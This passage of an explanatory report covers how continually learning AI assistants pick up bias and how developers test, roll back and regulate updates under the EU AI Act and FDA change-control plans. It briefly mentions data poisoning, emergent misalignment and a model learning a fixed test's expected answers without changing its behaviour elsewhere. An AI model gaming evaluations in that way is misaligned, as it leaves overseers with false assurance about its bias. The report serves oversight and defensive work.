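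In one test, a classifier learned five tasks in a row with elastic weight consolidation, and half the labels in some of the tasks were wrong. Erasing the suspected errors raised final accuracy from 69% to 78% on a set of ten image categories, and from 33% to 51% on a set of a hundred. On the larger set, however, the classifier also forgot more of its earlier tasks, and the measure of forgetting rose from 1.6 to 10.9. On real web images, where about 20% of the labels were wrong, accuracy rose by only about half a point. For social bias, the main difficulty is how the program identifies errors. In a collection where 90% of nurses are women, the program could mistake a correctly labelled male nurse for an error because he is unusual, and erasing that example would strengthen the stereotype.

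### Teaching principles

All these methods treat a prejudiced remark as data to resist or remove. A system that understood why the remark was unfair might hear it without adopting it. Constitutional AI is an attempt to train models on such reasons. As *Living constitutions* (2026) describes it, developers write a set of principles, and the model learns to criticise and revise its own answers using them.

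Developers can write the principles as strict rules or leave more to the model's judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude acknowledges rules cannot anticipate every situation, and that judgement should in principle cope better with change. There is some evidence that broad principles can work. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on a single principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, detected harmful content better than a model trained on human ratings. More specific principles gave developers better control over particular behaviours. The experiment did not test whether what the model had learned would last.

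The best evidence that the effect of teaching a model principles might last is indirect. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems to pre-training, which had a lasting effect, and describing good conduct is close to teaching principles. But the later conversations contained no arguments against those documents, and the documents did not protect a model from narrow training on harmful data.

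Other evidence suggests that principles can lose their effect. The fairness instruction in Ma and colleagues' experiment was an explicit principle, and its effect faded even though the model could read it every time. Bach and colleagues list constitutional training among the methods whose results later fine-tuning often undoes. *The Specification Trap* (2025) offers an explanation, arguing that the model learns which revisions count as acceptable and not what the principles mean. If so, new examples can change that pattern like any other. This argument is philosophical rather than experimental, and a model would not need to understand fairness deeply to apply a principle consistently. Researchers do not seem to have run the test needed to settle the matter, which would involve training one model on principles and another on examples alone, giving both the same biased conversations, and comparing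 them afterwards.

The written principles stay the same whatever the model learns, so a developer does not have to rely on the model's memory of them. A separate model with fixed weights could use the written principles to revise each new batch of conversations before training. If this reviewer reduced the share of nurses called "she" from 90% to 70%, the learner would settle at 0.7, or at 0.6 with a penalty of *k* = *h*, which is within the developer's limit. But the reviewer would need a specific principle, because an instruction to treat men and women fairly does not determine which share is right.

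## Testing, reversing and regulating updates

Some biased data still changes the model despite screening and limits on learning, so a developer has to test each update before many people use it and be able to undo it.

A cautious developer tests each update for bias before release, using the same prompts and scoring for every version, and decides in advance which results will block the release. An update that passes goes to a small share of users first, and the developer keeps monitoring its answers after everyone has it. The developer also keeps an earlier version available in case the update has to be withdrawn.

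### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose 1% of an assistant's answers are biased by the company's standard, and an update doubles that to 2%. The company gives *n* prompts to each version and counts the biased answers. By the usual convention, it calls a difference significant if two equally biased versions would differ that much in only 5% of tests. It also wants an 80% chance, known as the test's power, of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of prompts it needs for each version is

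*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²,

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates of biased answers, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For a rise from 1% to 2%, this is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300.

| Rise in biased answers | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|
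| 1% to 3% | 760 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 |

The formula assumes separate prompts for each version. Giving both versions the same prompts requires fewer of them, because the company can look only at the answers that changed. In the best case, where the update adds biased answers and fixes none, about 780 prompts are enough to detect the doubling.

These numbers are for one kind of bias. A company that tests for nine, such as race, gender and age, needs 2,300 prompts for each. It also has about a 20% chance of seeing a statistically significant rise in at least one after a harmless update.

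The blocking rule matters as much as the size of the test. If the company releases every update that is not significantly worse, a more biased update is more likely to pass a small test than a large one. A test with 500 prompts per version would miss the doubling about three times in four. A safer rule is to release an update only if the test shows that its bias is below the limit *L*. Suppose the limit is 2.5%, and an update gives 46 biased answers to 2,300 prompts, which is 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 2.6%, so the company would have to block the update or test it on more prompts.

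### Comparing each update with a fixed reference

A five-hour cycle like Cursor's produces 144 updates in a 30-day month. If each one raises the share of biased answers by 0.1 percentage points, none will stand out, because detecting a rise that small takes at least 163,000 prompts. Together they would raise the share from 1% to 15.4%. A company that compares each update only with the previous one could approve all 144.

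Comparing each update with the version at release would reveal the problem within days. After ten updates, or about two days, the difference is one point, and a test with 2,300 prompts has an 80% chance of detecting it. After 20 updates, detection is almost certain.

This example assumes that every update pushes in the same direction, as might happen if the same skewed group of users supplied the data each time. If each update were equally likely to add or remove 0.1 points, the changes would mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net change of about 1.2 points after a month.

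Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Out of 144 harmless updates, three or four will look significantly worse by chance. Repeating each failed test with new prompts would cut the false alarms to about one a year, but the company would then catch only 64% of real doublings instead of 80%.

### Trying an update on a few users

The main reason for a trial is that real users ask things no test writer thought of. Suppose the company that receives a million messages a day gives an update to a random 1% of its users. That produces 10,000 answers a day, too many for people to read, so a classifier has to score them. If it is as accurate as the screen in the earlier example, it flags 2.93% of answers when 1% are biased and 3.86% when 2% are. Because the other users supply plenty of answers from the old version for comparison, the company needs about 3,400 answers from the new one to detect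 this difference, which takes about eight hours.

That is longer than a five-hour cycle, and it covers only the average user. A group that sends 1% of the messages contributes 100 answers a day to the trial, so detecting the same doubling for that group takes more than a month. By then the company would have made over 160 more updates. A company that wants to protect small groups has to run larger trials, update less often or rely more on its fixed test.

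The trial also has to measure bias itself and not just approval, which misled OpenAI in its trial of GPT-4o.

### How a fixed test wears out

A fixed test contains nothing about politicians or companies that became known later, the kind of subject on which poisoning is probably most effective.

A model can also learn the test itself if the prompts appear on the web or in users' conversations, because later training may teach it the expected answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Even a secret test becomes less reliable when the company uses it to choose between updates. Suppose 20 candidate updates all give biased answers 2% of the time. On 2,300 prompts, their scores will vary by chance, and the best will typically score about 1.45%. A company that releases that candidate will seem to have removed about a quarter of the bias, although the true rate is still 2%.

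To limit this, the company can reserve some prompts for final checks and regularly replace others. Scores on new prompts are not comparable with scores on old ones, so the company should also test the reference version on the new prompts. This means it has to keep a working copy of that version, not just its past results.

Average scores can also hide changes that cancel each other out. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes a way to measure how much a modification has changed a general-purpose model. The method includes comparing individual answers as well as overall ability profiles.

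### Restoring an earlier version

OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o. Going back one version works well when a single update did the damage. After 144 small updates, going back one version would only reduce the share of biased answers from 15.4% to 15.3%. Going back to the original version would remove the bias but also a month of useful learning. A company can reduce this loss by saving versions at intervals, testing each against the original, and returning to the most recent one within its limit for bias.

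Restoring a model's old weights does not erase the notes an assistant saved while the faulty version was running. The restored model still reads those notes, which can bias its decisions, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The faulty version's conversations may also remain in the data for the next update, which could teach the model the same bias again.

A complete backup of a continually learning system includes the weights, the system prompt, the memory and a record of the training data. Resetting every user's memory to an earlier date would also delete harmless notes, such as a new address. If the system labels each note with the version that wrote it, the company can recheck only the notes from the faulty version, unless the system has since merged them with older ones.

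### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council (2024) made some of these precautions compulsory in the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or form part of a medical device. An assistant does not become high-risk just by learning from its users, but a company that uses one to build a recruiting tool must meet these duties.

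Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to use training and test data that meets quality criteria, and to look for and correct biases that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to deal with any feedback loops that arise. The Act's preamble also recognises that bias can arise in use and gradually increase. Curating the data once, before training, would therefore not be enough to comply.

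None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It changed some of the surrounding rules but kept Article 15's wording on feedback loops.

A company often needs sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find out whether its system treats groups equally, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends the exception to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI, where the data is strictly necessary and alternatives such as synthetic data would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its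 retention period ends. This deletion rule suits a single correction better than a test that a company has to repeat after every update.

Another change could weaken Articles 10 and 15 for some products, because it lets the Commission limit specific duties where other product laws already give at least equal protection.

The amendment also clarifies an exemption for systems already on the market when the duties begin. They are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a company releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and the tool keeps learning from recruiters' decisions, it is not obvious whether a long series of small changes to its weights would count as a significant change in design.

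### Changes planned in advance

Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the regulation think tank CERRE, explains that this is a change that the original assessment did not anticipate and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes from continued learning do not count if the developer predetermined and documented them and they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

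The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, described in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can include a change control plan when it applies to sell an AI device. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that the manufacturer can then make the approved changes without a separate authorisation for each significant one.

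A plan for a program that examines photographs of skin, for instance, might allow retraining every three months on new images from the same clinics. It might also require a fixed test on light and dark skin, and block any version whose accuracy on the two differs by more than three percentage points. It is unclear how many authorised devices have a plan or continue to learn in use, so it is hard to judge how well the approach controls bias.

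Both arrangements work best for changes that a developer can describe beforehand. A company cannot predict what users will teach its assistant over the next year, but it can specify how it will test the assistant and what results it will accept. A plan based on those tests and limits would require the company to choose a standard for bias before the assistant starts learning from users, and to keep to it afterwards.

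### Complaints about vagueness and cost

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, complain that Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle" but the Act defines neither word. They suggest that low variance in performance over time could count as consistency. On its own, this would be a poor safeguard against bias, because a system that is always equally biased has no variance. A company could also overlook slow drift if it measured variance over short periods. In the example of 144 updates, the bias changes by only about half a point in a day.

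The meaning of "continue to learn" is also uncertain. Nolte and colleagues apply the phrase to systems that keep updating their parameters. But Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which might include an assistant that adapts only by saving notes. Whether Article 15's rule on feedback loops applies could therefore depend on the disputed question of whether memory counts as learning. Nolte and colleagues think a system outside that rule may still have to deal with feedback loops, because the loops can reduce its accuracy.

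The line between a routine update and a substantial modification is equally unclear. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that retrains its hiring tool on the latest 12 months of applications, which slightly changes how well it performs for different demographic groups. In another example, a planned update to one hospital program improves its predictions of surgical risk but makes a second program, which uses those predictions, worse at detecting when patients deteriorate. Testing only the updated program would miss this harm.

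The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, such as a trial on a few users. CERRE points out that regulators might treat such a trial on an existing high-risk service as deployment of a modified system, which could then require a new assessment. If so, the law would discourage a useful safety check. The Act has a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, and CERRE wants guidance on how it relates to ordinary product trials.

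Defenders of the Act's flexible wording can reply that the right level of protection depends on the use. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act accepts some remaining risk and leaves the details to technical standards and Commission guidelines, but these have been slow to arrive. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk and leave compliance to later guidelines. The European Parliament and Council justified the postponement partly on the grounds that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

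CERRE warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. Such improvements could include correcting a bias. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to CERRE's project, and companies like these have an interest in lighter rules. But CERRE also suggests periodically checking whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, which would address the drift that comparisons with the previous version miss. It says regulators should weigh this benefit against the extra work.

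A new assessment may take less work than it first appears, because under EU product guidance developers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. For a large model, though, it is hard to know which aspects are unaffected, as Betley and colleagues showed in their work on emergent misalignment.
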